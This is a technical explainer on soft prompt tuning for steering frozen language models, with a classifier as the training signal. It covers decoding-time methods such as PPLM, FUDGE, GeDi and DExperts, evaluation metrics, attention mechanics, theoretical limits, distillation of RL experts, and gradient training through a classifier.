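# Soft prompt tuning for steering frozen language models, with a classifier as the training signal

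## Background: frozen models, prompts and classifiers

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors placed in a language model's input, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. It changes what the model writes without changing the model's weights. Here, soft prompts are used for steering, which means getting text with a chosen property (positive sentiment, a formal register, no toxic language) from a model that would otherwise produce it only some of the time. The training signal comes from a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to have the property. The classifier is needed only during training.

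Most of the early experiments used GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Current models are far larger and follow plain instructions far better. The older results below are useful for comparing the methods with one another, but they are a poor guide to how well any of them would work today.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. For each token in its input the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned during its original training. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each list has 4,096 entries. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the rest of the path for the usual design, the decoder-only Transformer. The model adds information about each token's position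 and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Every layer mixes information between positions, by a mechanism called attention, and hands on a new vector for each position. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. At the top, a final matrix converts the last hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

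p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model draws a token from this distribution (or takes the most likely one), appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

A model's weights are the numbers in its embedding table, layers and final matrix. Fine-tuning continues to adjust them with new data and produces another full copy of the model for every task. A frozen model's weights stay fixed while the steering is trained. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) reports that each fine-tuned copy of T5-XXL, a Google model, needs 11 billion parameters, while a soft prompt of five vectors needs 20,480. One frozen copy can serve many tasks, even within a single batch of requests, because each request carries its own prompt.

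Training a soft prompt by gradient descent requires access to the frozen model's internals. The training procedure calculates how the error would change with each number in the prompt, and this calculation runs backwards through all of the model's layers, even though the update changes only the prompt. A company that sells only text output does not provide this access.

A written prompt, such as "Write a cheerful review of this café", also steers a frozen model. Its tokens go through the embedding table, so whoever writes it is choosing from a fixed set of vectors. Because this set is discrete, gradient descent can't adjust the wording directly, and people search for better prompts by hand or with programs that try alternatives. Lester and colleagues instead gave the prompt its own trainable parameters. If the embedded input is a matrix X with one row per token, the soft prompt is a second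 matrix P with rows of the same width. The model receives P stacked on top of X, and training changes only P. No row of P has to match the embedding of any word. A written prompt of the same length is the special case in which every row does, so a soft prompt can in principle do at least as much, although people can't read it.

### What a classifier outputs

A text classifier takes a text x and estimates the probability that the text has the attribute a, usually written p(a|x). Many papers call the classifier a discriminator. The sentiment classifier in one of the first steering systems was only a single layer of about a thousand parameters on top of the language model's hidden states. Other classifiers are themselves language models, such as a guard model that takes a user's prompt and a response and returns the probability that the pair is safe.

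The meaning of "the attribute" depends on who labelled the training examples. The toxicity experiments in *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used a public collection of online comments, each rated by several annotators. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. The experiments excluded comments in between. A model trained on such data learns the clear cases, but we don't know how it will treat ambiguous ones.

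### The target distribution

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wrote the aim of steering as a formula:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

This formula is Bayes' rule. The left side is the distribution we want to sample from, that of texts given that they have the attribute. The right side is the frozen model's distribution multiplied by the classifier's probability for the attribute. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide these products by their total to make the probabilities sum to 1. The first factor keeps the text plausible, and the second favours the attribute.

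Suppose the text so far is "The film was", the attribute is positive sentiment, and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Base probability | Classifier score | Product | Target | Target, score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| fine | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

"Awful" loses nine tenths of its probability and "great" nearly doubles. "Fine" is still the most likely word because its probability under the base model is so high that a middling score is enough to keep it first. The target is conservative in that it consists of what the model would have written anyway, restricted to the cases where the attribute holds.

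The products sum to 0.495, which is the share of the base model's outputs that have the attribute, if the classifier is right. We could therefore sample from the target by generating texts freely, keeping each one with a probability equal to its classifier score, and discarding the rest. This procedure, called rejection sampling, would keep about half the texts here. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that it can be very inefficient in practice. If only one text in a thousand has the attribute, it discards an average of 999 texts for every one it keeps.

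In the last column, the classifier's score is raised to the power of 2. The probability of "great" rises to 0.47 and that of "awful" falls almost to zero. With a power of 3, "great" becomes more likely than "fine", at 0.57 against 0.43. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a power above 1 to push harder towards the wanted class. Yang and Klein mention the same adjustment but don't make it, because the result is no longer the Bayesian conditional distribution. Both positions seem reasonable. Even with a power of 1, the result is only as good as the classifier's probabilities, and a classifier that gives 0.6 where the true probability is 0.3 will distort it. But a higher power increases the classifier's influence, including the influence of its mistakes.

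The sum is easy to compute with three words, but with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens there are about 10⁸⁶ possible continuations of 20 tokens. Nobody can score them all, so every practical method avoids having to.

### Guidance while the text is being written

The earlier way round was decoding-time guidance, which brings the classifier in at each token as the model generates.

PPLM, a system by Dathathri and colleagues, changes the model's hidden states. A Transformer keeps a cache of internal vectors for the text so far and uses them to compute its next prediction. At every token, PPLM runs the model forward, computes which small shift in the cached vectors would raise the classifier's score, and applies that shift. It usually repeats this 3 to 10 times, then runs the model again from the altered cache and samples a token. Dathathri and colleagues found that this alone soon produces nonsense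 that the classifier scores highly. They therefore added a penalty for departing from the unmodified model's predictions and blended the altered distribution with the original one before sampling.

FUDGE changes only the model's output probabilities. For each of the 200 most likely next tokens, a small classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next. FUDGE multiplies this estimate by the model's probability for the token and renormalises, as in the table above. Yang and Klein train the classifier on the beginnings of texts, each labelled with the property of the whole text, so that it learns to predict how a text will turn out. In one test, the system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables it could already have produced "clear", but it put in "pretty" first, so that "clear"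 fell on the tenth. If the classifier were perfect and scored the whole vocabulary, sampling token by token would reproduce the target distribution for whole texts.

An ordinary classifier needs a separate run for every candidate token. GeDi avoids this with a class-conditional language model, one that predicts text given a label such as "positive" or "negative". Two parallel runs, one per label, give the probability of every possible next token under each. With the classes equally common, Bayes' rule then turns the pair into a classifier score for the whole vocabulary at once:

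p(positive | text) = p(text | positive) / [p(text | positive) + p(text | negative)]

The comparison also largely cancels out word preferences that don't depend on the label. For example, a model trained on film reviews tends to predict words like "cinematic" in both runs, whatever the label.

DExperts uses two small language models instead of a classifier. Liu and colleagues fine-tune one on text with the attribute (the expert) and the other on text without it (the anti-expert). At each step, they take the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits, multiply it by a strength α, and add the result to the base model's logits. This multiplies the base probability of each token by (p⁺/p⁻)^α, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities. The ratio can stand in for a classifier's score because text probably has the attribute if the expert assigns it a much higher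 probability than the anti-expert does.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods by generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it was so slow) and recording the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. For plain GPT-2 the share was 52.0%. PPLM only reduced this to 51.8%, while GeDi reduced it to 21.7% and DExperts to about 12%. Dathathri and colleagues had reported a much larger drop for PPLM, from 63.6% toxic samples to 4.6%, on strings designed to provoke racist output. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used very different prompts and ways of counting, but they show how much a method's measured effectiveness can depend on the test.

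### Why the classifier moved into training

All of these methods run the extra model for every token they generate. In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) timed how long each method took to generate 20 tokens, and did the same for a soft prompt they had trained beforehand with a classifier.

| Method | Seconds for 20 tokens | Multiple of plain GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.78 | 1.0 |
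| Soft prompt (DisCup) | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| GeDi | 1.86 | 2.4 |
| DExperts | 2.54 | 3.3 |
| PPLM | 37.39 | 48 |

Krause and colleagues had found much the same on the largest GPT-2, where PPLM took about 52 times as long as the plain model and their own GeDi only 1.6 times as long. Speed is therefore an overwhelming argument against PPLM but a fairly modest one against GeDi. Zhang and Song also objected that a guiding module separate from the generator tends to damage the text. Memory is a third consideration, and on a phone it may be the decisive one. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a language model with a guard model beside it needs about twice as much memory as the language model alone. The guard also has to wait for the complete response before it can pass anything on to the user.

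Moving the classifier into training also has drawbacks. PPLM lets a user adjust the steering strength during generation, and setting it to zero restores the original model. A trained prompt's strength is fixed during training, and each new attribute requires another round of training. DExperts needs so little access to the model that Liu and colleagues could use it to steer GPT-3 through a commercial interface that revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Gradient training of a soft prompt was impossible through that interface.

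According to *Every picture tells a story* (2022), Madotto and colleagues objected in 2020 to how much computation PPLM needed, and moved its control into adapters, which are small trained modules inside the model. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang trained vectors that act like extra tokens at every layer of a frozen model, with 0.1% as many parameters as the model itself. Lester and colleagues simplified this the same year by training vectors only at the input. Both methods learned from example outputs, without a classifier. In 2022, Zhang and Song added a classifier to judge candidate next tokens during training. In *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024), Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues used the classifier's gradient to update the prompt directly. Alfarra and colleagues have since used a guard model's judgments of whole responses, with language models of one to three billion parameters.

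### How researchers measure steering

Style accuracy, which Zhang and Song call correctness, is the share of generated texts that a classifier labels with the intended attribute. Ideally, this classifier is not the one used in training. The measure's weakness is that classifiers and people can disagree badly. In Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment experiments, human raters found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of plain GPT-2's samples, while an outside classifier found it in 52.2%. For a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to sound positive, the figures were 13.3% and 77.8%. Part of the gap probably comes from neutral text. The raters could answer "neither", but a classifier with two labels has to pick one, and it will pick the intended one about half the time by chance. A style accuracy of 50% on a two-label task may therefore mean that the method has no control over the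 attribute.

Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. It is computed by averaging −log p over the text's tokens under a separate language model, then exponentiating the result. If the scoring model gave every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. Lower perplexity means the text is less surprising to the model, but good writing can have high perplexity. Using a scoring model trained on modern English, Yang and Klein found an average perplexity of 333.8 for the closing lines of Shakespeare's sonnets, against 44.3 for GPT-2's attempts at the same lines. The choice of scoring model also affects the results for ordinary text, so perplexities from different papers are seldom comparable. Ajwani and colleagues, for example, score the output of GPT-2 Large with GPT-2 Large itself.

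Dist-n measures the variety of generated text by dividing the number of distinct sequences of n words by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four distinct words out of five, so its Dist-1 is 0.8. The score falls as the amount of text grows, because more of the sequences are repeats. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that a rival system got higher Dist scores in their comparison because they had drawn fewer samples from it. Gibberish also scores well. In the sentiment tests of Liu and colleagues, PPLM's output had a slightly higher Dist-2 than plain GPT-2's, even though its perplexity was 142 or more, against 29 for GPT-2.

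KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log [q(x) / p(x)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it generally changes if they are swapped. In the three-word example, the target's KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.26. KL does not measure whether a change was wanted. Raising "awful" from 0.30 to 0.65 and halving the other two probabilities also gives 0.26, although that change is in the wrong direction.

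For that reason, KL usually appears in training next to a classifier term. The combined loss is the average of −log p(a|x) over the steered model's texts, plus λ times the KL divergence from the frozen model. With λ = 1, the distribution that minimizes this loss is exactly the target distribution, and with λ = 0.5 it is the version with the squared score. In general, the classifier's score is raised to the power 1/λ. This holds if the steered model can produce any distribution, but a few dozen vectors in front of a frozen model can produce only some of them.

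## How learned vectors change what a frozen model writes

### The forward pass with a soft prompt

A soft prompt enters the model just after the embedding lookup. If the text so far has 12 tokens and the prompt has 30 vectors, the first layer receives a sequence of 42 vectors. The model then runs as usual, but it never outputs a token for a prompt position.

In GPT-2 Large each vector has 1,280 entries, so 30 vectors contain 38,400 numbers, about 0.005% of the model's 774 million weights. In 16-bit precision they take up 77 kilobytes.

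The learned vectors influence the text only through attention. The other parts of a layer work on one position at a time, so they can't carry anything from a prompt position to a text position. In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the text can't affect the hidden states of a prompt placed before it. Those states are the same for every request, and a server can compute them once and store them.

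### What a prompt does to one attention head

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses three frozen matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position. To update a position, the head scores each available key by its dot product with that position's query, then converts the scores into weights with a softmax. It outputs the weighted average of the values.

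Let C be the sum of exp(score) over the text positions and S the same sum over the prompt positions. Without a prompt, a text token with score s has the weight exp(s)/C. With the prompt, its weight is exp(s)/(C + S). If we write w = S/(C + S) for the share of attention that goes to the prompt, the new weight is the old one times (1 − w), and the same factor applies to every text token. The output is then

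output = (1 − w) × (attention over text) + w × (attention over prompt)

where each bracket is the average that the head would compute over that group alone.

The next table works this out for two text tokens and one prompt vector, with values of only two entries.

| Position | exp(score) | Weight without prompt | Weight with prompt | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "soup" | 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | (2, 0) |
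| "cold" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | (0, 4) |
| Prompt vector | 4 | none | 0.5 | (−1, 3) |

Without the prompt, the output is (1.5, 1). With it, w is 4/8 = 0.5, so the output is halfway between (1.5, 1) and (−1, 3), at (0.25, 2). "Soup" still has three times the weight of "cold". At another position, the query might match the prompt's key less well. If exp(score) for the prompt were 1 instead of 4, w would be 0.2 and the output would move only a fifth of the way. With a single prompt vector, the output always moves towards the same point, and the text determines only how far it moves.

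A version of this formula appears in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021), and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the prompt as a gate, with w as its setting. With several prompt vectors, the attention over them is a weighted average, so the point the output moves towards can differ between text positions. The number of vectors limits this variation. The heads of GPT-2 Large produce outputs with 64 entries, so 30 vectors can cover at most 30 of the 64 independent directions.

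In practice, prompts may use even less of this capacity. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found that attention spreads over the vectors of a trained prefix in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suspect that this is because each vector's key has to attract attention while its value has to push the output in a useful direction, and these demands compete because the key and value both come from the same numbers.

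### Prompts at the input and prefixes at every layer

Prompt tuning trains vectors only at the input, and the frozen model computes their keys and values in every layer. In prefix-tuning, Li and Liang instead stored trained keys and values for the extra positions at every layer. In GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers of width 1,024, each prefix position needs 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 parameters, 48 times as many as a vector at the input. Training these parameters directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix through an extra feedforward network, which they discarded after training.

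Li and Liang also tested how much the deeper layers contribute. The task was to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references on a scale of 0 to 100. The full prefix, with vectors at every layer, scored 69.7. Vectors at the input alone scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty, so adding more would probably not have closed the gap. They concluded that input vectors are not expressive enough.

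Lester and colleagues reached a different conclusion with larger models. They tested prompt tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using T5 models of five sizes. Prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning on the smaller models, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. Li and Liang used GPT-2 Medium, which has only 345 million parameters, so their result may be partly due to model size. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since picking the right label is easier than writing a correct sentence.

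Lester and colleagues say another advantage of prompt tuning is that the model can adapt the prompt's hidden states to each input. This is true of T5, whose encoder lets every position attend to every other, but not of a decoder-only model with the prompt at the front, where the prompt's hidden states are the same for every input.

### Starting values and length

Gradient descent needs starting values for the vectors. Lester and colleagues compared random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the task's answer labels. In the smaller models, the labels worked best and random numbers worst, but at 11 billion parameters the differences disappeared. Li and Liang found that the choice mattered a great deal when there was little training data. The activations of real words worked much better than random values, even when the words were irrelevant to the task, like "elephant".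 On a summarization task, "summarization" did slightly better than irrelevant words.

Most of the T5 models needed more than one vector, but the largest did well with just one. Going beyond 20 vectors brought only marginal gains, and going past 100 made results slightly worse for the larger models. In Li and Liang's experiments, the best length was about 10 vectors for the restaurant tables and 200 for summarizing news articles. Prefixes longer than these fitted the training data more closely but did slightly worse on new examples, a sign of overfitting.

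How well a tuned prompt works depends on how the frozen model was trained. Lester and colleagues tested this with T5, which was originally trained to fill gaps in text, with special markers in every input and output. When they tuned prompts for this version, only two of the five model sizes worked well, and the mid-sized models often failed to produce a valid answer label. The method became reliable after they trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text. They suspect that fine-tuning easily overcomes the tendency to write markers, but that a prompt has more difficulty because the model stays frozen.

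### What a prompt cannot change

Petrov and colleagues proved this intuition formally. In the soup example, "soup" had three times the weight of "cold" with and without the prompt, and no prompt vector could have changed that ratio, because the prompt affects only the common denominator. Full fine-tuning can change it by altering the matrices that produce queries and keys. They therefore predicted that a prefix can bring out skills a model already has but can't teach it a task that needs a new attention pattern.

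Experiments on very small transformers tested the prediction. One model, with a single layer and a single head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of the sequences entirely right. After full fine-tuning on descending order, it got 85% right, but with a tuned prefix of one vector instead, it got 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

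Another model, with four heads, learned four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each digit, and adding 2. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did one roughly at random. A prefix trained for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. This is close to what steering is supposed to do, since the model could already write all four kinds of answer and the prefix selected one.

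The last experiments used tasks the model had not been trained on. In a 40-layer model, a ten-vector prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, which combines two skills the model had already learned. It reached only 1% on a counting task, which required replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer model, a prefix scored 0% on the counting task, while a low-rank adapter (a small trained update to the model's weights) with the same number of parameters reached 92%, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain the failure.

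The theorem covers a single layer and compares the head with and without the prompt on the same text vectors. From the second layer on, those vectors are no longer the same, because the first layer's output has already moved. Petrov and colleagues worked out what this does to the next layer's scores in a simplified model that has only attention. Let tᵢ be the first layer's original output at position i, aᵢ the share of attention that position i gives to a one-vector prefix, μ the prefix's value, and H the frozen matrix that scores pairs of positions in the second layer. The score between positions i and j is then proportional to

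(1−aᵢ)(1−aⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + aᵢ(1−aⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + aⱼ(1−aᵢ) tᵢᵀHμ + aᵢaⱼ μᵀHμ

The term with tᵢᵀHtⱼ is the original score, scaled down. The term with μᵀHtⱼ is new and can favour some text tokens over others, so in the second layer "cold" could now score higher than "soup". Unlike fine-tuning, the prefix can't change H, so it can't supply a new rule for which query matches which key.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change a language model's attention patterns considerably, and more so the longer the prefix is relative to the input. It concludes that fixed attention can't be the reason prefix-tuning often performs badly. But the reported changes are compatible with Petrov and colleagues' theorem. A long prefix takes a large share of the attention, which changes the overall pattern even if the ratios within the text stay the same, and the theorem allows those ratios to change in deeper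 layers. The objection does make it less certain that the theorem's restriction matters in practice, since it applies to each layer separately and a model with dozens of layers has many ways around it.

### Proofs that prompts can do almost anything

Other theoretical results seem to point the opposite way, including one by Petrov and colleagues themselves. With a vocabulary of three words, a one-word input and a one-word reply, there are 3³ = 27 possible tables that assign a reply to each input. A prompt of one written word can select at most three of these tables, because there are only three such prompts. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single learned vector can select any of the 27, because the vector's entries encode the table and the model looks up the reply in it. They also compared the two kinds of prompt on a real model, LLaMA-7B. Trying each of its 32,000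 tokens alone as a prompt produced 24,426 different completions in total. Varying one learned vector produced 46,812 different ten-token completions, without exhausting the possibilities.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, asked whether prompting can change a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work. Some proofs show that a transformer can be designed to approximate any function of a certain class when given the right prompt. Others show that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite set of examples. Yu and colleagues proved that the memorization result does not hold for written prompts of reasonable length. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers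 with such prompts.

These theorems show that learned vectors have more capacity than words. They are much less informative about an ordinary language model, because its weights come from training on text and weren't constructed for a proof. If a model never had to look up answers in its prompt vectors during training, there is no reason to expect it to have a mechanism for doing so.

### Prompting as evidence

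*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect of prompts through the model's original training. Training text comes from many kinds of source, and to predict a passage well, a model has to infer the kind of source from the passage's beginning. Ideally, training produces a Bayesian predictor, which gives each kind of source a probability and updates these probabilities with every token. It then averages the predictions for each kind of source, weighted by their probabilities. A prompt therefore acts as evidence about the source.

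The researchers tested this on coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal answer. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin with a bias drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The ideal predictor for this data gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. They then tried to adapt the networks to a coin with a bias of 0.2. An ordinary prompt of six flips with one head moves the ideal prediction to 2/8 = 0.25, which is close, but six flips are weak evidence, so the next few will shift the estimate again. None of the 64 possible six-flip prompts gave optimal predictions, but six soft vectors did, by putting the network into an internal state that six real flips could not produce.

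The second target was a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The ideal predictor starts at 50% and quickly settles on one of the two values. Full fine-tuning achieved this, but no soft prompt did, even with 25 vectors. On the Bayesian account, this is because the networks started with a uniform prior over the bias, which evidence from flips can narrow to one peak but never to two.

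This is fairly encouraging for steering. The target distribution from the previous section is the frozen model's own distribution given that the text has the attribute, and evidence can shift a model toward that kind of distribution. Positive reviews are also familiar to any model trained on the web. An attribute that combines several unrelated kinds of text should be harder to steer toward.

One of the experiments doesn't fit the account, because soft prompts also worked on an untrained transformer with random weights, which had no learned skills to bring out. They brought it close to the ideal predictor for coins of unknown bias, although its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. Genewein and colleagues accept that soft prompts fall outside the strict Bayesian theory and say the limits of this more mechanical effect are unclear.

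### A test on reasoning models

Petrov and colleagues left open how far their limits apply to large models, since they had mostly studied toy problems. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 23 pairs of public models. Each pair consists of the same model before and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). The models had 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics, programming and multi-step work such as fixing bugs in real software. For each pair, the researchers sampled answers from the later version, the teacher, and generally kept those that passed an automatic check. They froze the earlier version, placed 256 trainable vectors before the question, and trained them to make the teacher's answers more likely. This training uses no classifier, but it shows how much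 a soft prompt can change what a frozen model writes.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the teacher's improvement that the prompt reproduces:

recovery = (prompted score − frozen score) / (teacher score − frozen score)

Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of the 23 cases, and in 15 the prompted model equalled or beat its teacher. On one set of software bugs, the frozen model solved 24.9%, the teacher 44.05% and the prompted model 45.65%. The lowest was 88%, in a case where the researchers didn't have the teacher's original training data and used substitute questions.

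These figures are probably somewhat too high. For each case, Zhang and colleagues compared several saved versions of the prompt, called checkpoints, and reported the one that scored best on the same benchmarks they used for evaluation, which is why they call these results exploratory. Some of the ratios also rest on very small differences. The highest recovery, 200%, comes from a teacher that was only 2.6 points better than the frozen model. In one of the software cases, the prompted model received the teacher's predictions of where the bugs were, but the frozen model did not.

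Another experiment in the same study gives an idea of how much the selection matters, because it always used the final checkpoint. The researchers trained one prompt for each of four subjects on a 4-billion-parameter model. The average recovery was 92%, but by subject their scores work out at about 97% for mathematics and for following instructions, 80% for science and 73% for programming. These results suggest that a soft prompt can recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning, typically about 90% but sometimes less.

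Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of vectors for one mathematics model, a version of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Its vectors have 2,880 entries each.

| Vectors | Trained numbers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,760 | 51.2% |
| 8 | 23,040 | 74.1% |
| 32 | 92,160 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 737,280 | 93.1% |
| 512 | 1,474,560 | 87.8% |

Two vectors were enough for half of the improvement, about 7 points on the benchmarks. The drop at 512 vectors may not mean much, because each figure is again the best over several checkpoints. In a separate run with 256 vectors, recovery fell from a peak of 92.6% to 85.7% by the end, a larger drop than the one between 256 and 512 vectors.

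Two explanations could reconcile these results with the limit described by Petrov and colleagues. The limit may be loose in deep models, where effects accumulate over many layers. Or the reinforcement learning may have taught the teachers few new skills and mostly made them use existing ones more reliably, in which case a prompt should be able to do the same. The recovery figures fit both explanations. A clearer test would use a task that the frozen model can't do at all, like the counting task in the small transformers.

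### How the prompt acts during writing

To find out what the vectors had changed, Zhang and colleagues tested the GPT-OSS mathematics prompt on 100 questions they had not used in training. They compared the models' next-token probabilities at every position in the same written solutions. On the teacher's solutions, the frozen model's KL divergence from the teacher was 0.225, and the prompt reduced it by 86.8%, to 0.030. The tokens whose probability rose most often included "But", "Check" and the question mark, while "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks became less likely. The frozen model tends to state a result and move on, but with the prompt it is more likely to check the result first, as the teacher does.

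If the learned prompt works like the instruction "check your work", a written instruction should have a similar effect. The researchers tested three written instructions in place of the learned prompt, two of which told the model to check its results. The best instruction closed 2.1% of the gap. Setting the model's reasoning effort to high closed none of it.

The measure favours the soft prompt, because training it to make the teacher's answers more likely is almost the same as training it to reduce this KL divergence. The instructions were a few handwritten attempts, and the analysis doesn't report how many problems the model solved with them. It does show that a short description of the new behaviour is a poor substitute for the vectors if the goal is to match the teacher token by token.

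A prompt at the front can influence a response by two routes. The response tokens can attend to it directly, or the question's tokens can attend to it and pass on its effect when the response attends to them. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. The model kept 80% of the prompt's improvement with only the direct route open, and 33% with only the route through the question. The figures add up to more than 100%, so the routes partly duplicate each other. Li and Liang's experiments with GPT-2 are consistent with these results. When they placed trained vectors between the input and the output instead of at the front, so that only the output could attend to them, the BLEU score fell by just 2 to 3 points.

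In a further test, the researchers replaced what each response token took from the prompt at one layer with the average over all response tokens. The share of the improvement that remained fell from 80% to 28%. If the prompt had added the same vector at every token, averaging would have changed nothing, so its effect must vary across the response. In the formula for a single head, the share of attention w or the mix of prompt vectors could vary, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. The test also covered only one prompt on one model, and no confidence intervals were reported.

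### Can people read a soft prompt?

Lester and colleagues tried to read soft prompts by finding the word whose embedding lies closest to each vector. The nearest neighbours of a vector were often variants of one word, such as "technology" and "technologies", which doesn't happen with random vectors. Prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, had many neighbours like "science" and "engineering". Answer labels also appeared among the neighbours, even when the vectors had started from random values. However, the prompts made little sense when read as sequences of words.

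Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a trained vector's nearest words can explain almost nothing about its effect. They started each vector at the embedding of a randomly sampled token, and in six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had that token as their nearest after training. Yet in five of these models the vectors had moved a long way, with a median cosine similarity to the starting token of only 0.25 to 0.34 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). This can happen because unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are usually almost at right angles, so a vector can move far from one word without coming near another. In GPT-OSS, the vectors barely changed direction and their nearest words stayed practically the same, even though training raised the share of the gap that the prompt closed from 2% to 86.8%.

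Khashabi and colleagues had already shown in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) that the nearest words can be misleading. They trained soft prompts to solve one task while keeping the vectors close to a text they chose, which could describe a different or even contradictory task. These prompts performed almost as well as unrestricted ones. A soft prompt whose nearest words spell out a harmless instruction could therefore make the model do something else, and the only way to find out what it does is to run the model with it and examine the output.

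## Training the prompt with the classifier's gradient

A classifier can score the prompted model's text, but its gradient can't pass directly back to the prompt because choosing discrete tokens isn't differentiable.

Suppose the text so far is "The service was" and only three words can follow: "slow" with a logit of 2.0, "fine" with 1.5 and "superb" with 0. If the model always takes the word with the highest logit, it writes "slow". A slightly different prompt might raise "fine" to 1.6, but the model would still write "slow" and the classifier's score would not change. When "fine" passes 2.0, the output switches to "fine". The derivative of the score with respect to the prompt is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the switching points.

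*Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) addressed this problem before soft prompts existed. It describes a system for rewriting sentences in another style, whose training loss includes a style classifier's judgement. The system replaces each chosen word with a continuous approximation so that the gradient can pass through. Ajwani and colleagues apply the same idea to a soft prompt.

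### From the classifier back to the prompt

Their method, Plug and Play with Prompts (PPP), needs only the openings of sentences as training examples, not the continuations. The frozen model, which they call the generator, receives the prompt vectors followed by the embeddings of the opening, and computes the logits o for the next token. PPP then divides the logits by a small number τ, the temperature, and applies a softmax:

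v = softmax(o/τ)

The vector v has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. At a low temperature nearly all of its weight falls on the token with the highest logit, so v is close to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by an embedding table picks out the row for that token. Multiplying v by the table gives almost the same row, with small amounts of the other rows mixed in. PPP does this with two tables, M_G from the generator and M_D from the classifier:

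next generator input = v · M_G
next classifier input = v · M_D

The first result goes at the end of the generator's input, and the second goes at the end of a parallel sequence that starts with the classifier's embeddings of the opening. This process repeats for a fixed number of tokens. The classifier then takes the parallel sequence and returns a loss that is low if the text seems to have the attribute. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can run from the loss through the classifier, through each v, and through the generator to the prompt. A second term, the fluency loss, penalizes departures from what the model would have written without the prompt. After training, the model generates ordinary tokens again.

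Both multiplications use the same v, so its 500th entry must stand for the same token in both models. The models therefore need the same vocabulary, though their embeddings can have different widths. All GPT-2 models share one vocabulary, so Ajwani and colleagues could pair GPT-2 Large with a classifier built on the smallest GPT-2. A sentiment classifier built on a different family of models would split the text into different tokens, and converting one set of tokens into the other is again a discrete step.

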